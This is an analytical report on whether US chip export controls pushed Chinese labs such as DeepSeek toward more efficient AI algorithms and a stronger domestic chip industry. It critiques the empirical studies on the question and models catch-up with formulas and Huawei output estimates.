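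More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a rate of about sixfold a year. It also measured directly how much less compute later models needed for the same capability. The median was about tenfold, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls this method "quite unreliable". *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

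These rates make V3's low cost much less surprising. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and Lin and Heim described it as a GPT-4-level model. Over 21 months, threefold annual progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 7, and sixfold annual progress cuts it by a factor of about 23. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency when it released V3. At the same two rates, a six-month lag means DeepSeek would have needed 1.7 to 2.4 times as much compute as those labs for the same result.

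The trend is an imperfect counterfactual. Most of the older data predates the controls, but the newer estimates include Chinese models, and American labs can adopt methods that DeepSeek publishes. If the controls had sped up Chinese research and the results had spread, the worldwide rate would also have risen, and DeepSeek would not stand out.

Efficiency progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale, for models of 2023 size) to a single change, the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. A lab can therefore have an unusually good year without any change in its incentives.

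### Papers and code after the controls

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked beyond DeepSeek to research and software across both countries. They counted papers posted from 2022 to 2025 on six topics:

- making models smaller
- adapting them cheaply to new tasks
- running them efficiently
- training them with less compute
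- saving memory
- running them on phones and other small devices

They classified the papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "quantization" and "GPU-hours". For each topic they calculated

(China − US in a given quarter) − (China − US in the third quarter of 2022).

After the October 2022 controls, China's count rose relative to the American count in several of these areas, including adapting models with little compute, running them efficiently, compressing them and using them on small devices.

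The calculation uses raw counts of papers, which is a serious problem because China's AI publications increased sharply relative to American ones, as Jin and colleagues themselves report. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency. China's total then doubles and the American total grows by half, while a tenth of each country's papers are still on efficiency. China now has 200 efficiency papers and the United States has 150, so the measured gap rises from 0 to 50 although neither country has changed its priorities.

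They also counted each author's contribution separately, so a paper with ten Chinese authors adds more than a paper with two. And many of the papers have little to do with export controls. A Chinese phone maker wants smaller models for its phones whether or not it can buy H100s, and methods for adapting a large model with little compute became more useful everywhere once companies released open-weight models.

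Jin and colleagues also studied "forks" on GitHub, which are copies of a software project that developers make to use or change it. They compared the weeks around four American policy dates: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks, and it was largest around the export controls.

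This result depends on a very rough guess at where developers live. Jin and colleagues counted every fork made before 18:00 as Chinese and the rest as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, so the "Chinese" period includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The "American" period runs from 2 p.m. to 8 p.m. in New York in October. A rise in interest in language models in Germany or India would therefore look like a Chinese response to American policy.

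The timing of the events is also a problem. Each event is compared with the week before it, and the week before the rule of 7 October 2022 fell almost entirely within China's National Day holiday, when many developers were away. Chinese activity would therefore have risen the following week even without the rule. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other projects, but this removes the holiday effect only if the holiday reduced forks of both equally. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the last event, and that release alone could have led many developers to copy related code.

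The study's findings on open-weight models show what happened more convincingly than they show why. The number of Chinese open-weight models grew quickly after 2022, and Alibaba alone released more than 100 in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. Chinese and American researchers mention these models in papers at similar rates. American patents often name American models but almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies are using Chinese models without disclosing it.

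Controls may make open models more attractive, because nobody can cut off access to a model that a company already holds. But China's government was already promoting open-source software in its 2021 five-year plan, before the chip controls. Competition also played a part. Baidu, the Chinese search company, cited DeepSeek when it dropped its commitment to closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

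### Other reasons Chinese models needed less compute

Some Chinese labs have probably saved compute by training on the outputs of American models, a practice loosely called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had done this. Early versions of DeepSeek's models often identified themselves as ChatGPT, but this is not proof, because ChatGPT's writing is widespread online and Chinese developers could have collected it by accident. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, of distilling from its model Claude. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens this way, according to Epoch AI. For comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models.

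Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs several-fold. The savings vary a lot between skills. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8% on the science questions.

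A model distilled from Claude benefits from compute that Anthropic paid for, so its low training cost makes the Chinese lab's own methods look better than they are. The controls may give labs more reason to distil, but American companies could remove much of the benefit by restricting access to their best models. Distillation can't explain why V3 uses a tenth as many operations per token as Llama, though, because that difference comes from the model's design.

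Lack of money would also make many Chinese labs economise on compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Start-ups with such small budgets would look for low-cost methods whatever chips cost. This explanation works less well for DeepSeek, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said money was not his problem and SemiAnalysis estimated that the lab had spent over $500 million on chips.

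The skills of DeepSeek's staff are a better explanation for its efficiency research than the chip controls. Its parent company, High-Flyer, used AI to trade shares and also did high-frequency trading, in which firms spend heavily on faster computers to react a few billionths of a second before their competitors. Allen reports that American AI labs recruit engineers from the same industry. High-Flyer already had 1,000 GPUs in 2019, three years before the controls, and its engineers were used to improving its computers before it had any difficulty buying chips.

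Price competition gives labs another reason to cut costs, although low prices don't always reflect low costs. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output when OpenAI was charging $60 for its comparable model, o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very small one.

DeepSeek was still pushing costs down in 2026. Its V4-Flash-0731 has 304 billion parameters, and DeepSeek charges $0.27 per million output tokens for it, about an eighth of R1's original price. Willison noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it ahead of MiniMax's M3, which has 428 billion parameters. V4-Flash-0731 takes up 167 gigabytes, or about 4.4 bits per parameter, well below the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used in V3. But prices have fallen quickly everywhere. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5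 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so an eightfold fall in 18 months doesn't point to an effect specific to China.

### Labs with little compute outside China

If a shortage of compute is enough to produce efficiency research, labs that are merely short of money should produce it too, and several have. The French start-up Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, a year before V3. Ai2, Lambert's employer, also built a mixture-of-experts model. Ai2's later model, Olmo 3, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, partly thanks to distillation. Export controls did not stop either organisation from buying Nvidia's best chips.

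Having less compute does not seem to make labs more inventive overall. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which have some of the largest stocks of chips, developed modern transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that guide training, and reasoning models. Labs with little compute may be more willing to try risky methods that could save a lot of it, but they can test fewer of them. Epoch AI thinks these labs probably don't find new methods faster than rivals with more compute, and may well find them more slowly.

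DeepSeek came closer to the American frontier than Mistral or Ai2 did. The controls could be part of the reason, but DeepSeek also had far more chips than a typical small lab. Lambert counted it among the organisations with the most compute in the world, even by the lower estimates of how many chips it had.

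## How far can better algorithms make up for missing chips, and who benefits from them?

A lab with fewer chips can match a lab with more if its algorithms need proportionally less compute. To catch up this way, Chinese labs would have to improve their algorithms faster than American labs for several years and keep much of the improvement to themselves. Research on past progress gives no strong reason to expect either. Whether or not China catches up, better algorithms reduce the compute that anyone needs to reach a given capability.

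### Closing a fivefold gap

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a rival with a fifth of the leader's chips needs algorithms five times as efficient to match it. Suppose the two start with equally good algorithms. Suppose also that the leader's algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of past progress, while the chip shortage raises the rival's growth to 4.5-fold. The rival then gains on the leader by a factor of 4.5/3, or 1.5, each year and catches up after ln 5 / ln 1.5, or about four years.

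The rival needs longer if the leader learns from it. If half of the extra gain, in log terms, also reaches the leader, the leader's efficiency grows by 3 × √1.5, or about 3.7-fold, a year. The rival gains only 1.22-fold a year and needs about eight years. In general, let G be the hardware gap at the start, a the rival's extra yearly gain, s the share of that gain (in logs) that reaches the leader, and h the factor by which the hardware gap widens each year. The time to catch up is

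ln G / [(1 − s) ln a − ln h].

If the bottom of this fraction is zero or negative, the rival never catches up. Starting from a fivefold gap, the formula gives:

| Rival's extra gain per year | Share reaching the leader | Hardware gap widens per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | none | no change | 4 |
| 1.5-fold | half | no change | 8 |
| 1.5-fold | all | no change | never |
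| 1.5-fold | none | 1.2-fold | 7 |
| 1.5-fold | none | 1.5-fold | never |
| 1.1-fold | none | no change | 17 |

The hardware gap is probably widening. The Institute for Progress forecasts that Chinese compute would grow by about 90% in 2027 if firms could keep renting chips abroad, and by about 30% if they could not. If American compute grows 2.5-fold, as fast as worldwide chip sales have grown, the gap would widen 1.3-fold in the first case and 1.9-fold in the second. To keep China's relative position, Chinese algorithms would have to improve faster than American ones by the same factors.

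Chinese firms could make up for the controls much more easily than they could catch up with the United States, because most of the gap would exist without the controls. If the controls make compute 60% more expensive for Chinese firms, as the AI Futures Project estimated, the firms would have 1.6 times as much compute without them. An extra 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms each year would cover that loss in 14 months. Even a single lasting 1.6-fold gain would be enough, provided the controls caused it and the cost of compute rose no further. The controls could therefore backfire while China was still far behind.

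Both calculations depend on whether a chip shortage can make efficiency grow faster. DeepSeek's record doesn't show that it can, since Epoch AI judged that the lab was behind the leading American labs in efficiency when it released V3. Four studies of research in general are also relevant to this question.

### How much compute an invention takes

A chip shortage does little harm to research on algorithms if that research needs few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers used these innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and earlier models of the same families. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

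About half of the 36 innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half needed no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. Nine took hardly any operations because they calculate exactly the same result faster, so their inventors could test the speed without training whole models. Some of these nine still required many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

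Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware. But hardware requirements are growing. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. The computing speed that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the increase. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use the equivalent of 1,000 H100s for about a month, performing 10²⁴ operations.

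China as a whole has far more chips than that, but a single lab may not. The estimates cover only published experiments, and leave out failed ideas and later tests on larger models. If 19 projects fail for each one that succeeds, and all use the same amount of compute, each success in 2028 takes as much compute, including the failures, as 20,000 H100s provide in a month. That many chips is a large part of what even a well-supplied Chinese lab owns, and the lab also needs chips to train models and serve users.

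The true compute requirements could also be lower, because most researchers in the sample had plenty of compute and little need to economise. With less, they could have tested ideas on smaller models and stopped unpromising experiments sooner. The sample also leaves out the methods that closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and nobody outside those labs knows how much compute it took to find them.

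### Methods that work best at large scale

An idea can take little compute to invent and still be most useful to developers with a lot of compute. The transformer is the best example. Barnett estimates that its inventors used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on eight older Nvidia chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Yet its advantage over earlier designs grows as models get larger.

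*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides training methods by how their benefit changes with scale. Compute-independent methods help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent methods help a lot at large scale but help little, or even do harm, at small scale. The paper measures the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs. In the original transformer experiments, for example, the best older model for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. A basic transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ for a result at least as good, a gain of about 23-fold.

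They classed the transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent. Their compute-independent methods include FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory, and rotary embeddings, which give the model each word's position in a text. They tested several methods on small language models of two sizes. Together, the compute-independent methods gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and made roughly no difference to the larger one. These results fit the classification, but both models were too small to show the large gains that compute-dependent methods are supposed to bring.

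*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that compute-dependent methods produced most of the progress that economists and forecasters have measured. The researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time, and most of the changes improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, improved efficiency 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Methods that save compute often overlap, so a lab can't expect to multiply the savings reported in papers.

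The team then trained transformers and older recurrent networks at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The recurrent network needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If that trend holds up to the scale of a typical 2023 training run, the gap there would be 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, reduces the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7. In log terms, these two changes account for 88% of the gain since 2012 that the researchers could explain, which totals about 3,360-fold for a typical 2023 run. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total may be as little as 20-fold.

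The 352-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation, from models that a laptop could run to training runs of about 10²² operations. Still, the smaller measured gains suggest how a rival with less compute would fare. Judging by how quickly the transformers improved with size, they needed about 27 times as much compute to reach the higher level of accuracy as the lower one, while their advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. If the advantage keeps growing at that rate, a lab with a fifth of the leader's compute would get a little over half of the leader's gain from a change like the transformer. A change that made the leader's compute go ten times as far would make the rival's go about five times as far. Both labs would improve, but the gap in effective compute would grow from fivefold to more than ninefold.

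Chinese labs are not small developers, though. Sanderson and colleagues think mixture of experts works best in training runs of more than 10²³ operations, and DeepSeek used over 30 times that many to train V3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by contrast, counts mixture of experts as a twofold gain at every scale. Chinese labs are therefore at some disadvantage because some gains depend on scale, but they can still use the main methods.

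A shortage of chips may harm Chinese labs more when they search for new algorithms than when they use existing ones. If an idea looks mediocre in a small model and excellent in a large one, a lab has to use a lot of compute before it can tell that the idea is good. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes from this that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, which is nearly the opposite of what Barnett concluded. They differ mostly because they looked at different stages of research. Barnett counted the compute used in the paper that introduced each idea, while the later study measured how much the idea helped once developers used it in large models. A Chinese lab could have invented the transformer with the chips in one server, but it would have needed many more to learn how well the transformer worked in large models.

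### Can more researchers replace missing chips?

A lab that can't run many experiments might hire more researchers to design better ones. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research compute and research labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

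Their first model relates each company's choice of inputs to the prices it faced:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much more research compute companies use per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily.

The second model allows for the growth of the models themselves. Researchers who want to improve a large model have to test ideas on fairly large models, so what counts is the number of near-frontier experiments they can run. With T for the compute a company spends on training, the equation becomes

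ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant.

This time σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

The same facts can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a lab increases its research compute per employee a hundredfold. The first equation gives ln 100 = σ ln 10, so σ is 2. But suppose training the lab's largest models also takes a hundred times as much compute. Each employee can then run no more near-frontier experiments than before, and the second equation gives a σ of zero. The lab bought more compute because it was cheap in the first reading, and because each useful experiment had become larger in the second.

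The data can't settle which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As they point out, this is nearly the same as assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could make their second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the results inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. That would make research compute about nine times training compute, rather than a third of it.

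Both estimates weaken the claim that scarcity makes a rival more inventive. If σ is 2.58, Chinese labs can make up for missing chips by hiring, so the controls barely slow their research. But according to the theory of directed technical change, a shortage would also give them less reason to look for ways to save compute. If σ is near zero, they have a strong reason to look, but the shortage keeps them from running the experiments they need. The critics' argument is strongest if σ is below 1 but well above zero.

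A middle case is easier to put into numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

which implies a σ of 1. With equal staff and a fifth of the research compute, a rival would progress a little less than half as fast as the leader. If the leader's efficiency grew threefold a year, the rival's would grow 1.7-fold. To keep pace, the rival would need 3.7 times as much research labour, and to reach the 4.5-fold growth in the example above, it would need 6.6 times as much. The exponents are only a guess, and the formula leaves out everything a rival learns from other labs' papers and models. That omission is a large one for Chinese labs, which have stayed within months of the leaders with much less compute.

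Research labour also increasingly depends on chips, because AI systems now do part of the work at the leading labs and need compute to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats the compute available to run these systems as the size of a workforce, and better algorithms as population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI did all of the research, a rival with a fifth of the chips would have a fifth of the researchers and run a fifth of the experiments, so by Greenblatt's formula it would progress a fifth as fast. Chinese labs can still make up for some missing chips with human engineers, but this will help less as AI takes over more of the work.

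### Anthropic's account of its own progress

The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, a leading American lab. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan was the lead author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws, which link a model's performance to its size and compute, central to AI development. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates have usually been too high. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many used much less.

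A run of 10²⁶ operations is within China's reach. Huawei's Horinger data centre could finish one in about five weeks if its chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's. So American labs seem to owe much of their lead in models of this size to methods that Chinese labs don't have. Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more compute, since the statement covers only most of them.

But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab may need a modest amount of compute to train its final model and a great deal to work out how to train it, as one would expect if promising ideas have to be tested at large scale. In that case, a chip shortage would mainly slow the search for better algorithms, and Chinese labs could avoid some of the damage by copying what American labs discover.

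American labs try to prevent that. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said its aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

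### Who gains from published methods

Chinese labs have been much more open. DeepSeek has described its main methods in detail, and anyone may use them. A published method gives the largest absolute gain to whoever has the most chips. Suppose American companies can serve 100 million people with their chips and Chinese companies can serve 20 million. If a Chinese lab publishes a way to serve twice as many people with each chip, the Americans can serve another 100 million and the Chinese another 20 million, while the ratio stays at five to one.

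Some methods help their inventor more than other labs because they solve a problem the others don't have. DeepSeek avoided splitting each multiplication across several chips because the H800's links were slow. Labs with H100s have less use for that method, so it mainly benefits Chinese labs even though DeepSeek published it. But this kind of invention mostly offsets the harm done by the controls. To get further than they would have without the controls, Chinese labs would need methods that save memory or arithmetic on any chip, and American labs can use those too.

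The clearest documented case of an American organisation adopting a Chinese method involves reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from the results. The usual approach requires a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt should do. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a cheaper approach, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's score r with the average for the group:

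advantage = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group).

GRPO makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Using the group average instead of a second model saves developers memory and compute. Nvidia used GRPO in 2025 to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which also learned from answers written by DeepSeek's R1. Ai2 based Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on GRPO and added refinements, including some from ByteDance.

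Nvidia and Ai2 publish their methods, so outsiders can see what they borrowed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't, so outsiders don't know how much they have taken from Chinese papers. Meta changed to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, a few months after V3 came out, but Google had published on the method years earlier, so the timing is weak evidence that Meta took the idea from V3. The share of Chinese gains that reaches the leading American labs, s in the formula above, could be anywhere from small to nearly all. Those labs can read the papers and have enough chips to test the methods.

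Chinese labs also learn from American research. Of the 17 innovations in Barnett's catalogue that DeepSeek used in V3, DeepSeek had developed only five. Barnett adds that developers tend to cite their own work, so DeepSeek's real share was probably smaller. Chinese labs could therefore lose much if American companies published less, as they were already doing before the chip controls had much effect. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They expected new methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs and labs that make the same discovery independently.

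If Chinese labs keep publishing and the leading American labs don't, American labs benefit from both countries' research. Chinese labs could respond by keeping their best methods secret too, but they would lose some of the influence and outside help that openness brings them.

### A steady lead and falling thresholds

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to recognise 93% of the pictures in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. This also benefits the developer with the most compute, which can stay ahead while others reach its earlier level.

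Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a rival has 20 and a small developer has 1. A dangerous capability, such as finding serious security flaws without human help, takes 100 units with today's algorithms, so only the leader has it. If everyone's algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and nobody buys more chips, the rival reaches the capability after 18 months and the small developer after about four years and two months. If a chip shortage in the rival's country raises everyone's growth to 4.5-fold a year, because its labs publish what they find, the rival needs 13 months and the small developer about three years and one month. The leader still has five times the rival's effective compute, but the small developer reaches the capability 13 months earlier.

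When both sides improve faster, even the lead shrinks if measured in time, because the rival reaches the leader's current level sooner. If hardware also grows 2.5-fold a year on both sides, a fivefold gap in compute amounts to a lag of about ten months when efficiency grows threefold a year, and eight months when it grows 4.5-fold. This crude calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, but the result is close to the lags of four to eight months that evaluators found for Chinese models in 2026. Faster progress on both sides may therefore be another reason why a large compute gap goes with a modest lag.

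How much a lead is worth depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that some applications have a ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Software could already read more than 99% of handwritten digits correctly in the early 2000s, so later leaders in that task gained almost nothing. If a military application has such a ceiling, a country that reaches it two years late then has the same capability as the leader. But a small advantage may be decisive in direct contests, such as breaking into computer networks defended by the other side's AI. An American lead of constant size would therefore protect against some Chinese uses of AI and not others.

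A leader can also use its head start to prepare. Companies with the strongest models could find and repair security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that such preparation may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Preparation also takes time, and the leader has less of it when shared progress is faster.

Open-weight models let other developers skip the cost of training, since they only have to run the model. Pilz and colleagues consider releasing a model's parameters irreversible because the developer can't withdraw the copies. If chip shortages have led Chinese labs to release more of their models openly, the controls may have spread capabilities to third parties more than any gain in training efficiency could.

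Kaplan's figures have also raised doubts about whether governments can restrict dangerous capabilities by monitoring large stocks of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a proposal to publish algorithmic advances openly, which assumes that monitors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If companies can train frontier models with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, clusters too small to attract attention might soon be enough to exploit those advances. Chip export controls have the same weakness. They can keep China's total compute well below America's for years, but each improvement in algorithms lowers the number of chips that China, or anyone else, needs for a given dangerous use.

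## Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

The controls have sent Chinese chipmakers many more customers while restricting their access to the machines, foreign factories and memory they need to make good chips. Huawei has nearly doubled its output of AI chips in a year, but measured in computing power, that output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's. A boost to Chinese chipmaking could last much longer than a boost to efficiency research, because the machines, suppliers and engineers' skills would remain if the United States lifted the controls. It would also mainly help China, whereas training methods that Chinese labs publish help American labs too.

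### How losing Nvidia can help Chinese chipmakers

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, according to Epoch AI. As the early critics expected, customers who could no longer rely on Nvidia ordered more Chinese chips. Based on orders it already had, Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) points out that with enough demand at home, Chinese firms can cut their costs, pay for research and justify larger factories.

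Manufacturers also learn from the volume itself. A factory prints many chips on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and the yield is the share of them that work. If defects land at random, then roughly

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI gives the example of a factory that gets 70% of its phone chips right, at 1.37 square centimetres each. With the same defect rate, about 0.26 per square centimetre, only 12% of AI chips measuring 8 square centimetres would work. Huawei builds its newest AI chip from pieces of about 4 square centimetres, which would have a yield of about 35%. If engineers then learned to halve the defect rate, the yield would rise to 59%, and the factory would get 1.7 times as many good pieces from the same machines.

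Published estimates of the real yields vary a lot. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes most of Huawei's chips, had yields below 50%, compared with 90% at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the same generation of technology. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates of only 5% to 20% for Huawei's AI chips. Either way, SMIC has a lot of room to improve with practice.

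Software improves with use too. Epoch AI thinks a helpful cycle could develop, in which labs short of Nvidia chips move work to Huawei's Ascend chips, find faults in Huawei's software and tell Huawei what to fix. Huawei has also designed its new chip to run code written in the style of Nvidia's CUDA. So far the cycle has barely started. Huawei's software is still years behind CUDA, and Chinese labs choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

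### Output and market share in 2026

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to research firm IDC's figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell 44% over the same period, to 678,000. Alibaba's chip company T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

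Part of Huawei's larger share comes from Nvidia's decline. If Nvidia had shipped as many chips as it did a year earlier, and other companies had shipped what they actually did, Huawei's share would have been about 23% instead of 28%. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips while Huawei's rose by about 270,000, so Huawei's increase made up for only about half of Nvidia's decline.

Other accounts of the market don't fit these figures well. Huawei's Eric Xu said around the end of September that Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). That may be true of later months, but it contradicts IDC's count for the first half. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the Chinese suppliers' combined share above half. Nvidia stated in its annual filing that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's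 data centre market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's figure of 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in six months, unless IDC counts products or sales channels that Nvidia leaves out.

A share of units also says little about computing power. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia would sell 5.9 million chips equal to 23 million H100s. IFP had forecast in October 2025 that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, compared with 6.89 million for American companies. By the US regulators' measure a B300 equals about 3.8 H100s, so the estimates of Huawei's output can go on one scale:

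| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with | Huawei's output as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, low | 240,000 | all American companies | 0.9% |
| IFP, high | 610,000 | all American companies | 2.3% |
| Epoch AI | 880,000 | Nvidia alone | 3.8% |

IFP's low figure came from SemiAnalysis, which expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut Huawei's output by more than half. Its high figure came from Bloomberg, which expected output to grow. Epoch AI's later estimate includes 750,000 chips that use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. To reach that estimate, Huawei would have to ship about 60% more chips in the second half of the year than IDC counted in the first. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) was more pessimistic than either. According to its *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei would have less than half of Nvidia's output even after a hundredfold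 increase by 2027. This is inconsistent with Epoch AI's figures.

Smaller designers seem to be behind their targets. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, a goal that Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* described as a test of how many chips SMIC could manufacture. IDC's figures imply that Cambricon shipped only about 100,000 in the first half of the year.

### Performance against Nvidia

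Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Its memory is about as fast as the H100's. Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as the 950DT with 8-bit numbers and almost seven times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI expects the gap to grow to 17.5 times in 2027, when Nvidia's next generation of chips is on sale.

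The gap is smaller per dollar. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer equal memory speed per dollar. The 950DT could therefore be reasonable value for generating answers to users, which depends mostly on memory speed. Huawei also links 384 chips into one fast system, compared with Nvidia's 72, and plans a system of 8,192. The planned system can't let every chip communicate with every other at full speed, so its performance will depend on the software.

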